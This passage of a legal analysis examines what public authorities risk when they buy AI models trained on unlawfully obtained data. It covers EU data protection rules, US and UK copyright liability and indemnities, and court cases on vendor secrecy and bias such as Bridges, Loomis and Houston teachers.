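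Anonymity is hard to prove because the likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training set, or of obtaining it through queries, even by accident, must be insignificant. Regulators must consider all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use to get the data. The EDPB does not accept a claim of anonymity without evidence. *The EDPB Consistency Opinion 28/2024 on AI models* (Jambert and De Cicco, 2025) lists evidence that a developer can offer, such as its choice of sources, outside audits and tests of whether attackers can reconstruct training data. A city relying on anonymity therefore still has to ask its vendor for evidence, but about what the model reveals rather than how the developer obtained the posts.

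Hamburg's data protection authority had argued in a July 2024 discussion paper, more permissively, that large language models do not store personal data, and that training them unlawfully therefore does not make it unlawful to use them. If courts adopted that view, the GDPR would rarely give buyers of language models a reason to ask how they were trained. The accountability gap remains even when a model counts as anonymous under the EDPB's stricter test. The forum posts helped make the chatbot useful whether or not traces of them remain in it, yet the GDPR gives the people who wrote them no claim against the city for using the model.

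### What changes when the buyer is a public authority

Article 6 of the GDPR lists six legal bases for processing personal data, and the EDPB is most explicit about one of them, legitimate interest. A company relying on it must identify a real and lawful interest and show that the processing is necessary and that people's rights do not override the interest. At that last step, regulators should consider how serious any breach by the developer was, what risks it creates for the people whose data the developer used, and safeguards such as filters that the buyer cannot remove.

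Public authorities cannot rely on legitimate interest when performing their tasks. A benefits office normally relies on its public task, which must have a basis in EU or national law. It does not carry out the legitimate interest balancing test, so the EDPB's most detailed reasoning does not directly apply to it. The office probably still has to check how the model was trained, because the EDPB derives that assessment from the controller's duty to demonstrate lawfulness under Articles 5 and 6, and this duty applies on every legal basis.

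Guidance for the EU's own institutions supports this reading. The separate regulation that governs them does not offer legitimate interest as a legal basis. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees them, expanded its guidance on generative AI in 2025 (EDPS, 2025). According to A&O Shearman's *Parliament publishes study on interplay between AI Act and digital frameworks*, the guidance tells institutions to identify a legal basis for each stage from development to deployment, and to verify that the developer of any third-party model did not process personal data unlawfully. The guidance does not bind a city, but it requires this check from public bodies that never perform the balancing test for legitimate interest.

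The city also has to show that the processing is necessary for its task. A law on housing benefit may well cover the data of people who claim it. But the forum users may live in another country and never have claimed anything, so the city would have to explain why it needs to process traces of their posts to run a benefits service. That would be difficult if it could buy a comparable chatbot without this history. The city could reply that the traces are incidental and that filters keep them out of the answers, which a regulator might accept for a low-risk tool. This argument about necessity goes further than the EDPB does, and no court appears to have tested it on a purchased model.

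Under Article 21, people can object to processing based on a public task as well as on legitimate interest. The controller must then stop unless it shows compelling grounds or needs the data for legal claims. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out, in discussing legitimate interest, that the difficulty of removing someone's data from a trained model is not a compelling ground. Because Article 21 covers both bases, a city could not dismiss an objection just because its vendor finds removal hard. However, a forum user would first have to discover that the city's chatbot contained their data.

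When police investigate crimes, they come under national laws that implement the Law Enforcement Directive, which the EDPB's opinion does not cover. The directive also requires police to process data lawfully and to be able to show that they do. The processing must be necessary for a policing task and have a basis in law, and police may use biometric data to identify people only where strictly necessary. The GDPR, however, governs a vendor's training of a model for the commercial market. If that training broke the GDPR, a regulator examining the police would have to consider how the breach affects the lawfulness of their processing under the laws that implement the directive. It could apply the EDPB's assessment by analogy.

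*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), a study of a very large dataset scraped from the web, raises the possibility that police could use a facial recognition system trained on that dataset. It suggests that EU citizens might challenge the processing under law enforcement rules or human rights law. If the EDPB's sliding scale applied, a police force would have to check such a system far more closely than a city would have to check a chatbot. Having a lawful policing task would not by itself show that the force needed this particular system.

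### Erasing the model and what customers lose

When a regulator finds that a developer trained a model unlawfully, it can issue a fine, temporarily restrict the processing or order the developer to erase the affected part of the dataset. If partial erasure is impossible, it can order the developer to erase the whole dataset, the model or both. The measure must be proportionate, so the regulator considers how serious the breach was, how much data it involved, what risks people face and whether the measure is technically and financially feasible. *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*, by the law firm CMS, also lists retraining among the orders a regulator might make. The EDPB itself mentions retraining as a remedy the developer can apply, which may make a harsher order unnecessary.

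These measures affect the city in different ways. The chatbot can keep running after the developer deletes the training dataset, because a trained model does not need the dataset to produce answers. If the developer hosts the model and has to erase it, the service stops. If the developer retrains the model, the city has to test the new version. If the city runs its own copy, an order against the developer does not remove that copy. Article 19 of the GDPR generally requires a controller that erases personal data to notify those who received it, and the EDPB notes that this may require a developer to notify its customers. Once notified, the city has little excuse for keeping its copy, and the regulator can make a separate order against the city.

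Customers can quickly lose a service because of how its model was trained. In 2023, Italy's regulator, the Garante, temporarily restricted ChatGPT after finding that OpenAI lacked an appropriate legal basis for collecting and processing the personal data it used for training. OpenAI blocked the service in Italy for about four weeks. The Garante later fined OpenAI €15 million, and OpenAI said it would appeal. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) observes that the order targeted the service, although the disputed data had been used to train the underlying model. OpenAI supplied both, but the paper warns of legal difficulties when different companies supply them, which is common in government purchases. A regulator might restrict the integrator's chatbot for a breach that only the model's developer can fix.

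American regulators have already required companies to delete models. In 2021 the FTC made Everalbum, a photo storage company, delete facial recognition models it had built with users' photos, after alleging that it had misled users. Regulators may find it harder to order the deletion of a general model that many government agencies depend on heavily, because its developer could argue that deletion would disrupt benefits offices and other public services, and ask for a milder measure.

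Italy has a stricter rule. Article 2-decies of its data protection code bans the use of personal data processed in breach of data protection rules, with separate provisions for court proceedings. The EDPB cites it as an example of national law that regulators may have to consider. If an Italian city's chatbot retained the forum posts, the ban might apply even if the city had made a careful assessment, because it depends on how the data was processed and not on what the city knew. But the article does not mention models, so a city with an anonymous model could argue that it holds no personal data for the ban to cover.

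### Fines that may not reach the buyer

Article 83(7) of the GDPR lets each member state decide whether, and how heavily, regulators may fine its public authorities. Germany generally excludes such fines. Ireland caps them at €1 million for public bodies that do not act as businesses, and Sweden caps them at 10 million kronor. A German city may therefore face no fine for using a model trained without a legal basis, even though the company that trained it risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For policing, the Law Enforcement Directive leaves penalties to national law. Sweden's regulator fined the police over Clearview under the Swedish law on criminal data.

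There is a reasonable case for exempting public bodies from fines, because a fine on a benefits office may reduce the money available to claimants and return it to another part of the state. Regulators can still reprimand the office, order it to change its practices or ban the processing, and a ban may matter more to an agency than a modest fine. But a ban applies only from the day the regulator imposes it, so without the threat of a fine, an agency has little to lose by buying a model first and checking how it was trained only when someone complains.

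### The opinion's authority and the proposed amendments

The EDPB's opinion is guidance to regulators, not legislation. Jambert and De Cicco, who work in the EDPB's secretariat, explain that national regulators must take "utmost account" of it in specific cases, and that disagreement can lead to a binding EDPB decision. Courts can interpret the GDPR differently. The EDPB had eight weeks to produce the opinion, with a possible six-week extension, which made public consultation difficult.

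The opinion covers only the questions that Ireland asked. It examines training without a legal basis, but not other breaches, such as failing to inform people. Velli (2025) notes in *Processing Personal Data in the Context of AI Models* that the opinion also does not cover the special categories of data that Article 9 protects, including health data. Posts about benefits often mention illness or disability, so even a thorough assessment that follows the EDPB's opinion could miss a serious problem with the city's chatbot.

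No published decision from 2025 or 2026 appears to have applied the opinion to a buyer. Disputes have centred on developers. In May 2025, for instance, the higher regional court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on adult users' public posts, accepting that Meta had a legitimate interest.

Legislation may soon make such training easier to defend. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to say expressly that companies may rely on legitimate interest when they develop and operate AI. The EDPB and EDPS's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) called this provision unnecessary, because companies could already do so in some cases. EU governments still kept the idea in their negotiating position, which the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) on 21 October.

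Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus* that under the governments' text, a new Article 88bis, companies would still have to weigh their interests against people's rights. Safeguards and the right to object would apply whatever the legal basis. But the campaign group noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that AI companies' commercial interests would generally prevail and that the promised safeguards merely repeat existing duties. If noyb is right, a buyer's check would find fewer breaches because the law would permit more training. An agency would still need another legal basis for its own tasks, unless the final text also lifted the bar on public authorities.

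A proposed Article 25a could affect buyers more directly. It concerns pseudonymised data, which has had names and other identifiers removed but can still be linked to individuals by someone with extra information. Cornelißen reports that under the governments' text, such data would not be personal data for a third party that cannot identify the people in it. A city might then argue that traces of forum posts in its chatbot are not personal data for the city, even if the developer could identify the writers. That would put the city in nearly the same position as a buyer with an anonymous model. A processor, however, would still be subject to the GDPR.

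*Making Simplification and Improvement Come True* (Wendehorst, 2026) describes an alternative from the European Law Institute, under which an organisation using AI would benefit from the new rule only if the system met the required safeguards. If removing personal data would take disproportionate effort, the developer could first block it from appearing in the system's answers, then delete it when that became feasible, for example at the next major revision. This would protect agencies from suddenly losing a service, but the forum users would have to wait longer for their data to be deleted.

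None of this is law yet. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the governments' position, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027. Negotiations between the governments and Parliament can begin only then. Ströbele Romero (2026) writes in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the camps in Parliament were still far apart in early October.

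## Who is liable when a government uses a model trained on infringing copies?

Data protection law can apply to the buyer of a model because the model may retain personal data, which the buyer then processes. Copyright law covers fewer acts, chiefly copying a work, distributing copies of it and performing or displaying it in public, and benefiting from someone else's copying is not one of them. An agency whose vendor trained a model on pirated books therefore has a good defense if the books' publisher sues, unless the model reproduces a passage or a court treats the model itself as a copy.

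A special rule can reverse this position for US federal purchases. If a contractor infringes copyright for the federal government and with its consent, the copyright owner can sue only the government.

### Who copies, and when

Suppose a federal benefits agency subscribes to an AI assistant that summarises medical evidence. The developer trained the model partly on textbooks from a pirate website, and the publisher has found out.

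The developer copied the books when it downloaded them and again when it used them for training. The agency took no part in either act, and US copyright law does not make it liable merely for buying the model.

Supplying the model is a separate act, which infringes only if the model contains a copy of the books. A trained model consists of numbers that record patterns in its training data, but models can memorise passages and repeat them. An agency that uses the assistant over the internet receives answers without holding the model. If the agency installs the model on its own servers, it copies the model and any textbook passages that a court would find the model contains.

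If the assistant answers an employee's question with a page from a textbook, the vendor's computers have made a new copy, which the agency may then file or publish. The publisher could accuse both the vendor and the agency of infringement. This risk exists even if the developer paid for every book, because a licence to train on a book doesn't necessarily allow customers to receive its pages.

### When the owner can sue only the United States

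The federal rule, section 1498(b) in Title 28 of the U.S. Code, *Patent and copyright cases*, grew out of patent law. In 1918 the Supreme Court held that a shipbuilder following the Navy's detailed specifications could still be sued for patent infringement, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *Immunities and Defenses for Government Contractors, Part 2* (2026). Congress extended protection to contractors within months, partly because of wartime production, and added copyright in 1960.

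The rule applies when a contractor, subcontractor or anyone else infringes while acting for the government and with its "authorization or consent". The copyright owner can then sue only the United States, in the Court of Federal Claims, and only for money. *FAR Overhaul*, the revised part 27 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), confirms that the owner cannot get an injunction (a court order to stop), so the agency can keep using the assistant even if the government loses the case.

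The owner may also recover less than it would from a private company. The government owes "reasonable and entire compensation", including the minimum statutory damages, normally $750 per work. A private defendant that infringes wilfully can owe up to $150,000 per work. Owners have three years to sue, though that period is paused while an agency considers a written claim. Cases can take years. Geospatial Technology Associates sued several agencies over its software in March 2016, and in May 2024 the court ruled that its claims still had to go to trial, according to Crowell & Moring's *Contractor’s Copyright Infringement Claims Raise Issues That “Must be Addressed at Trial”* (2024).

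Where section 1498(b) applies, the agency cannot argue that the vendor alone is responsible for the infringement, because the copyright owner can sue only the government. The owner loses any chance of stopping the use but gets a defendant that can always pay.

### Does the rule reach the training?

The rule probably doesn't cover the training of most general-purpose models. A developer that copied textbooks in 2023 to build a product for general sale was acting for itself, so the publisher can sue it in an ordinary federal court and ask for an injunction. The agency, which signed up two years later, is not part of the case.

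A developer might reply that the rule doesn't require a government contract. The law-firm alert *Intellectual Property Lessons from the Government Contracting Industry* makes this point, with an emphasis on patents. The developer might add that the government can consent even after a suit has begun. In *Hughes Aircraft* (1976), a patent case, the Court of Claims listed intervening in a pending suit among the ways the government can consent. But the developer must also have been acting for the government when it copied, and a later sale doesn't change whom it was working for in 2023. The developer's argument would be stronger for a model it trained solely for defence agencies.

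Training under a contract is a closer case. If the contracting officer, the official who manages the contract for the agency, gives the developer textbooks and tells it to train on them, the developer is copying for the government and the government's consent is easy to infer. The inference is much weaker if the contract calls only for accurate summaries and the developer chooses pirated books on its own. The FAR has a standard clause that gives contractors express consent to use patented inventions, but Wiley points out that it has none for copyright, so consent usually has to come from the contracting officer's directions. Wiley also describes *Sevenson*, a patent case in which the court protected a contractor whose use of an invention was necessary to meet the contract's specifications, but would not have protected one that chose the invention independently. A developer that could have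 licensed the textbooks would struggle to show that it needed pirated copies.

A federal agency that specifies the training data may make itself the only defendant, but if it leaves that choice to the vendor, the vendor is liable. Copyright law therefore gives the agency some reason not to ask about training data, while European data protection law has the opposite effect.

The place of training also matters, because section 1498 does not apply to claims that arise in a foreign country. If the developer copied the books on servers in Ireland, the publisher could sue under Irish law, and the US government's consent would not move the case to the Court of Federal Claims.

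The rule applies most clearly to a model's outputs. An agency employee who copies a textbook page into a public leaflet makes the United States a direct infringer, if anyone is. If the vendor's system generates that page for the employee, the vendor is at least acting for the government. The vendor would argue that an agency ordering a text generator consents to its normal output. The publisher would answer that summarising medical evidence did not require copying its book. If the court found consent, the publisher probably could not avoid the rule by accusing the vendor of inducing the agency to infringe. The Federal Circuit rejected that tactic in a patent case, *Astornet* (2015).

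### What the training cases mean for customers

US courts still disagree about whether training infringes copyright. Developers usually rely on fair use, a defence that depends on the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market.

In June 2025 Judge William Alsup held in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training AI on books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) explains. Anthropic agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, roughly $3,000 per book. Mills's *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (2026) reports that the settlement won approval in July 2026. The settlement required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files but not its models, so customers did not lose a service. It also left authors free to sue over outputs, where an agency is most involved. Another judge ruled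 for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, also in June 2025, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* notes that both decisions depended on the evidence in each case.

On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit became the first appeals court to rule on AI training, holding that Ross Intelligence had not made fair use of 2,243 headnotes, or short summaries of points of law, from the legal database Westlaw. Ross had used them to train a system meant to compete with Westlaw, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*. The judges emphasised that this was not a generative AI case, as Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports. Madigan (2026), writing for a rights holders' group in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, expects the reasoning to spread. For now, the ruling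 is most relevant to an agency buying a tool that replaces the source its developer copied.

The federal government buys these products and has also sided with their developers in court. On 1 September 2026, the Justice Department told the judge hearing the combined copyright cases against OpenAI that training language models is fair use. It said that integrating AI "will be critical for U.S. national security capabilities" (quoted in ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026, *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits*). It also argued that paid licensing would put US companies at a competitive disadvantage (reported in Albanese, 2026, *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*).

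The filing may not represent a settled policy on purchasing, since it took key agencies by surprise, according to *Scoop* (Fischer and Flynn, 2026). The judge is free to ignore it, as the law professor Sag (2026) points out in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*. It also doesn't help OpenAI under section 1498, because the department argues that training was fair use, not that OpenAI did it for the government. And the department treats outputs as a separate use, so by its own reasoning, an agency whose model reproduced a textbook page could not defend the copy by showing that the training was lawful.

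Courts in Europe have considered whether a model is itself a copy, a question that matters more to a customer that installs the model. In November 2025 the High Court in London ruled on Getty Images' case against Stability AI, the developer of an image generator. Getty had dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. The court rejected Getty's argument that the model was an "infringing copy", because the model did not store Getty's pictures. Getty obtained permission to appeal. Under UK law, importing an infringing copy for anything other than private and domestic use is itself an infringement if the importer knows, or has reason to believe, that the copy is infringing. If Getty's argument succeeded on appeal, a British agency that downloaded such a model after reading about the judgment would find it hard to argue that it had no reason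 to believe the model was an infringing copy.

A regional court in Munich reached nearly the opposite conclusion a week later in a case brought by GEMA, a German music rights society. Simple prompts could make OpenAI's models produce song lyrics almost word for word, so the court found that the models contained the lyrics and that this amounted to copying. It held OpenAI, not the users who typed the prompts, responsible for the outputs. That is reassuring for an agency that uses a chatbot over the internet, but on the same reasoning, an agency that installs such a model on its own servers would be copying the lyrics itself.

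Developers may not be able to avoid European rules by training elsewhere. *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight* (Constantin, 2026) contrasts the US filing with Recital 106 of the EU's AI Act. Under that recital, companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU should have a policy for respecting EU copyright, wherever the models were trained. They must also publish a summary of the training content.

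All these cases are between rights holders and developers, and none of the rulings orders a government to stop using a product. Under section 1498, no copyright owner can force a federal agency to end its contract, but the standard commercial contract lets the agency do so at its own convenience if it pays for the work done and reasonable costs. Changing a federal purchase because of how the developer trained the model is therefore a policy choice.

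### What an indemnity pays for

*Part 52 solicitation provisions and contract clauses* sets out the standard terms on which federal agencies buy most commercial software. The paragraph headed "Patent indemnity" also covers copyright. It requires the contractor to cover the government's liability for actual or alleged infringement "arising out of the performance of this contract", provided the contractor receives reasonable notice. If the textbook publisher won against the United States in the Court of Federal Claims, the agency could seek reimbursement from the vendor.

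These terms come from the FAR rewrite that began in 2025. Agencies adopted the new text through deviations, which let them depart from the published regulation before the formal rules change. Defence contracting officers have used the new part 27 since February 2026 under the Office of the Assistant Secretary of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 27*. Crowell & Moring's *FAR Part 27 cross walk* shows only wording changes in the passage on section 1498. The text could still change, since formal rulemaking began in June 2026 with 12 proposed rules planned, according to *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026). The General Services Administration, which runs many shared federal contracts, uses its own version of the commercial terms, *Contract Terms and Conditions*, which replaces several paragraphs but not the indemnity.

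The federal indemnity has limits that an agency could easily miss:

- Training that finished before the contract may not "arise out of" its performance.
- An addendum to the contract takes precedence over the indemnity paragraph if the two conflict, so a vendor can negotiate narrower cover there.
- The vendor does not pay for consequential losses caused by defects in items the agency has accepted, unless an express warranty provides otherwise. If the benefits agency had to replace the assistant and redo a month of summaries, it might bear that cost itself.
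- The general reimbursement clauses in part 27 cover only patents. An agency buying a custom system outside the commercial rules may have to add a copyright indemnity.

Vendors also offer indemnities, which matter most to cities and other buyers without the federal terms. In September 2023 Microsoft promised to defend commercial customers sued over the output of its Copilot assistants, if they had used the built-in guardrails and content filters. A month later Google made separate promises covering its training data and its models' outputs, but the promise on outputs excluded customers who deliberately tried to infringe. OpenAI's terms for business customers excluded cases where the customer should have known that an output was likely to infringe, ignored safety features or modified the output. The exclusion for modified output is a problem for government because agencies often require staff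 to check and correct AI-generated text before using it, and an employee who corrects a summary could end the agency's indemnity.

Some vendors' terms also require the customer to indemnify the vendor. The federal commercial terms cancel such a clause if it would commit an agency to spending money Congress has not provided, even if an employee has clicked "I agree".

An indemnity determines whether the agency or the vendor pays. The publisher is not a party to it and keeps any claim it had. Nor does an indemnity make a developer's unlawful copying lawful, and the agency still benefits from that copying. An agency with generous cover may have less reason to ask where the training data came from. The indemnity is also worth little if the vendor can't pay. Ross closed its research platform in 2021, citing the cost of the lawsuit, five years before it lost the appeal. A customer with an indemnity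 from Ross would have lost the product first, and then perhaps the indemnity too.

### States, cities and the British Crown

Section 1498 protects only the US federal government and those acting for it. State agencies have immunity from copyright damages claims, and the Supreme Court held in *Allen v. Cooper* (2020) that Congress had not validly removed it. A copyright owner can still ask a federal court to order state officials to stop infringing. Cities have neither protection, so an indemnity is worth more to a city than to a state or federal agency.

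In Britain, Crown use is the government's power to use certain intellectual property without the owner's permission. Under the Patents Act 1977, a government department, or a company it authorises in writing, can use a patented invention for the services of the Crown, and the owner is entitled to compensation. Similar powers cover designs, but copyright has no general equivalent. The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 lets the Crown copy a work that the owner sent it in the course of public business, but only for the purpose the owner sent it for or a related purpose the owner could have anticipated. This would let a department copy a drug company's safety report while reviewing the drug, but not authorise a vendor to train a model on pirated textbooks.

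Under the Crown Proceedings Act 1947, copyright owners can sue the Crown for infringements that its servants or agents commit with its authority. Courts cannot grant an injunction against the Crown, but they can declare the owner's rights. Local councils and police forces are not part of the Crown, so courts can grant the ordinary remedies against them, including injunctions.

| Buyer whose use infringes | Damages from the buyer | Order to stop the buyer | Claim against a vendor that also infringed |
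|---|---|---|---|
| US federal agency | Yes, in the Court of Federal Claims | No | No, if it acted for the government with consent |
| US state agency | Generally no | Possible, against officials | Yes |
| US city | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| UK government department | Yes | No, only a declaration | Yes |
| English council or police force | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A British vendor therefore cannot use a department's order as a defence. A publisher could obtain an injunction against the vendor and shut down a hosted service, which it could not have done by suing the department. The US rule, section 1498, avoids such interruptions, which was a large part of its purpose when the contractor was building warships. The case for it is weaker when the product is a writing assistant and a competing vendor could supply another. EU law is narrower. Member states may allow unlicensed use of works for public security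 or for the proper conduct of administrative, parliamentary or judicial proceedings. A police force might rely on such an exception to copy a document as evidence, but applying it to a commercial developer's training would be much harder.

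## Can an agency excuse itself because the vendor will not disclose how its system works?

An agency cannot check a vendor's training data for privacy, copyright or bias problems without facts that the vendor may refuse to give. Babel Street would not name its data sources even to Canada's Privacy Commissioner. An agency can argue that it should not be blamed for what its vendor withheld. In 2020 the English Court of Appeal rejected that argument for the legal duty to consider whether a system might discriminate. US courts have disagreed on the related question of whether a government may use a secret calculation against someone who cannot check it.

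### Bridges and the duty to find out

South Wales Police began trials of live face recognition in 2017, using NeoFace Watch, software licensed from the technology company NEC. Officers mounted cameras on vans or poles at large public events. The software measured each passing face, compared it with a watchlist of 400 to 800 people and scored the similarity. If a score passed a threshold, an officer compared the two pictures before deciding whether to alert colleagues nearby. Over about 50 deployments the system may have scanned 500,000 faces, nearly all belonging to people of no interest to the police.

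Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, said the cameras had captured him twice in Cardiff, on a busy shopping street and at a defence exhibition. He challenged the police on privacy, data protection and equality grounds. The equality claim relied on the public sector equality duty in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, which requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. The police had written an equality impact assessment at the start of the trial. Bridges objected that the assessment considered only direct discrimination, and not whether the software might work less well on women or people of colour (Maxwell and Tomlinson 2020, *Proving algorithmic discrimination in government decision-making*).

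A lower court dismissed the claim because there was no evidence that the software was biased. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal reversed that decision. It said the lower court had "put the cart before the horse", because the duty exists to make public bodies look for bias before anyone can prove it.

The police had relied partly on the officer who reviewed each match. The judges replied that people also misidentify faces and that a later safeguard does not replace information the police should have gathered at the start.

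The police also offered statistics from one of their officers, who had reviewed 290 alerts, 208 of them false, and saw no sign of bias. He classed 98.5% of the people in the false alerts as "white north European". Among alerts for women, 82% were false, compared with 66% for men. He attributed the difference largely to two women on the watchlist with very generic features. But he could not know who had walked past the cameras without triggering an alert, because the system deleted those faces almost at once. If nearly everyone in a crowd is white, nearly all the false alerts will involve white people, even if the software is much worse at telling black faces apart.

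Anil Jain, a computer scientist who gave evidence for Bridges, explained that a face recognition system can make more errors for a group that is poorly represented in its training data. Paul Roberts, who ran face recognition at an NEC subsidiary, answered for the vendor that the training data contained roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities. He would not disclose its precise makeup, size or sources because he considered them commercially sensitive. Jain replied that the police could not assess the software for bias without that information, but acknowledged that he could not say whether it was biased.

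The judges did not choose between the two experts. At paragraph 199 they held that the police had "never sought to satisfy themselves", through their own checks or an outside tester's, that the software had no unacceptable racial or sex bias. They said NEC's wish for confidentiality "may be understandable", but it did not enable the police to meet a duty they could not delegate. The police had obtained Roberts's statement only after Bridges sued, so the statement could not show that they had considered the matter beforehand.

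Bridges won on two other grounds. The rules left officers too much discretion over where to use the cameras and whom to put on a watchlist, and the data protection assessment was deficient. The court declared that the police had acted unlawfully, and the police did not appeal.

### What the ruling leaves out

*Bridges* concerns bias, not how NEC obtained its photographs, so it gives an agency a strong reason to test a product but little reason to investigate its origins. A force can comply by having someone test the finished software on a balanced group of volunteers, without learning whose faces trained it or whether those people consented. A vendor could even improve its test results by unlawfully scraping more faces from under-represented groups.

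The equality duty also concerns process rather than outcome. The official summary, the Court of Appeal's *The Queen (on the application of Edward Bridges) v The Chief Constable* (2020), notes that there was no clear evidence that the software was biased, but the police still broke the law by failing to make reasonable enquiries about bias. A force that made those enquiries, found a small bias and considered it seriously could still meet this duty, although the Equality Act separately prohibits discrimination. The duty "does not require the impossible", so a vendor's refusal to answer may still count in an agency's favour if the agency has tried every other reasonable way to find out.

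The reasoning can extend to other laws that require an agency to inform itself. Maxwell and Tomlinson compare *Bridges* with *Ewert v Canada* (2018), in which a Métis prisoner challenged the psychological tests that prison authorities used to assess his risk. Canadian law required the authorities to take "all reasonable steps" to use accurate information. The Supreme Court of Canada found that the authorities had breached this duty because they knew of credible concerns that the tests were unreliable for Indigenous people and had not researched whether they were. In the Netherlands, the government kept secret the workings of SyRI, a system for detecting benefit fraud, so the court reviewing it could not tell how serious the risk of discrimination was and counted that uncertainty against the government.

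Both *Bridges* and *Ewert* involved evidence that similar tools could be biased. Maxwell and Tomlinson leave open how much testing courts would require for a new kind of algorithm when no such evidence exists. A buyer of training data that nobody has questioned could similarly argue that it had no reason to check it.

### Testing and litigation since 2020

In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, published tests of the NEC facial recognition software used by police in London and South Wales. NPL did not need NEC's training data for these tests. It found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups at the recommended threshold, but at lower thresholds the software produced more false matches for black people.

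Some police forces continued to rely on vendors. Essex Police chose software from Corsight, an Israeli company, and began using it in August 2024. The force's *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026) lists two sets of US test results that Corsight provided during procurement as evidence for the equality duty, and repeats Corsight's statement that the tests had found its bias to be among the lowest of any algorithm. But according to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*, the US standards institute that ran one of the tests held no information to support that claim or the accuracy figures Corsight cited. The institute publishes its results, so the force could have checked them. The campaign group Big Brother Watch accused the force of taking the company's claims at face value.

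Essex then commissioned independent tests, published in March 2026. Cambridge University researchers found that the system was significantly more likely to identify black participants correctly than others, so a black person on a watchlist was more likely to be caught. NPL also found the highest rate of correct identification for black men and the lowest for white men, but the difference was not statistically significant. The force paused its deployments because of the possible bias. It later said it had revised its procedures and was confident it could resume. By then the cameras had registered about 2.6 million faces.

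At least 13 police forces have used live facial recognition, according to Wilding and Booth's *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. The UK's data protection regulator now says all forces should routinely test for bias, including bias from training data (Sky News, *Essex Police pauses use of live facial recognition cameras*, 2026).

How much a police force must learn from its vendor still depends mainly on *Bridges*, because the next major court case did not develop that ruling on vendor secrecy. In April 2026, Holgate and Farbey (2026), in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, dismissed a challenge to the London force's 2024 policy on live face recognition. The claimants argued that the policy left officers too much discretion over where and against whom they used the cameras. Page (2026), in *The legality of police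 live facial recognition policy*, points out that the narrow focus on whether the policy was clear and foreseeable enough left significant questions unanswered.

### A prisoner and a group of teachers

The US Constitution guarantees due process, which requires fair procedure when the government takes away a person's liberty or property. A secret score can make the procedure unfair if the person has no way to show that the score is wrong.

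Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates a person's risk of reoffending. The scores put him at high risk. The judge mentioned them when sentencing him to six years in prison. The vendor, Northpointe, treated its method as a trade secret and would not reveal how it weighed the factors. Loomis argued that he could not challenge a score without knowing how the company had calculated it.

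In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could check the information used to produce the score, which came from his own answers and public records. The sentencing judge had also relied on other factors and said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. For future cases, the court barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required reports to warn judges that the method is secret and that some studies have questioned its treatment of minority offenders. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote separately that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem.

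The Houston school district used EVAAS, a system from the software company SAS, to estimate how much each teacher had improved students' test results. Teachers could lose their jobs over low scores. SAS kept its equations and source code secret, and the district could not recalculate the scores itself. The district said that correcting an error in one teacher's score would mean rerunning the analysis, which could change all the other teachers' scores.

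In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court rejected most of the teachers' union's claims but let its due process claim go to trial, because the teachers had no meaningful way to check their scores. The judge did not order the vendor, SAS, to reveal anything. The judge wrote that if a secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secret intact. The district settled later that year and agreed not to use unverifiable scores to dismiss teachers.

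The results differed partly because the Houston decisions depended more on the score. The Wisconsin court treated COMPAS as one factor among several, while the Houston district could dismiss a teacher because of an EVAAS score. Loomis could also correct a mistake in his answers or criminal record, whereas the teachers could not confirm that the district had scored them correctly even if they knew their students' results. This second difference is weakened by the fact that checking the inputs does not reveal whether a formula weights them sensibly. The Houston ruling also has less authority because a trial court issued it before any trial.

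Neither US court asked what the agency should have learned before buying the system, which was the central question in *Bridges*. Due process also protects only the person facing the decision, so someone whose records helped train a risk tool, but who never appears before the court that uses it, could not bring either claim.

### What vendors disclose when agencies ask

An agency can try to avoid the position of South Wales Police by asking about training data before it buys. The GovAI Coalition's FactSheet, a standard form with 23 open questions, is meant to help agencies do this, and more than 300 public bodies have used it. Kuehnert and colleagues analysed the 39 completed forms that the coalition had received by October 2025 and interviewed nine vendor representatives and ten officials. Two researchers scored the forms separately on a three-point scale from the Center for Democracy &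 Technology, an advocacy group, then resolved any disagreements between their scores.

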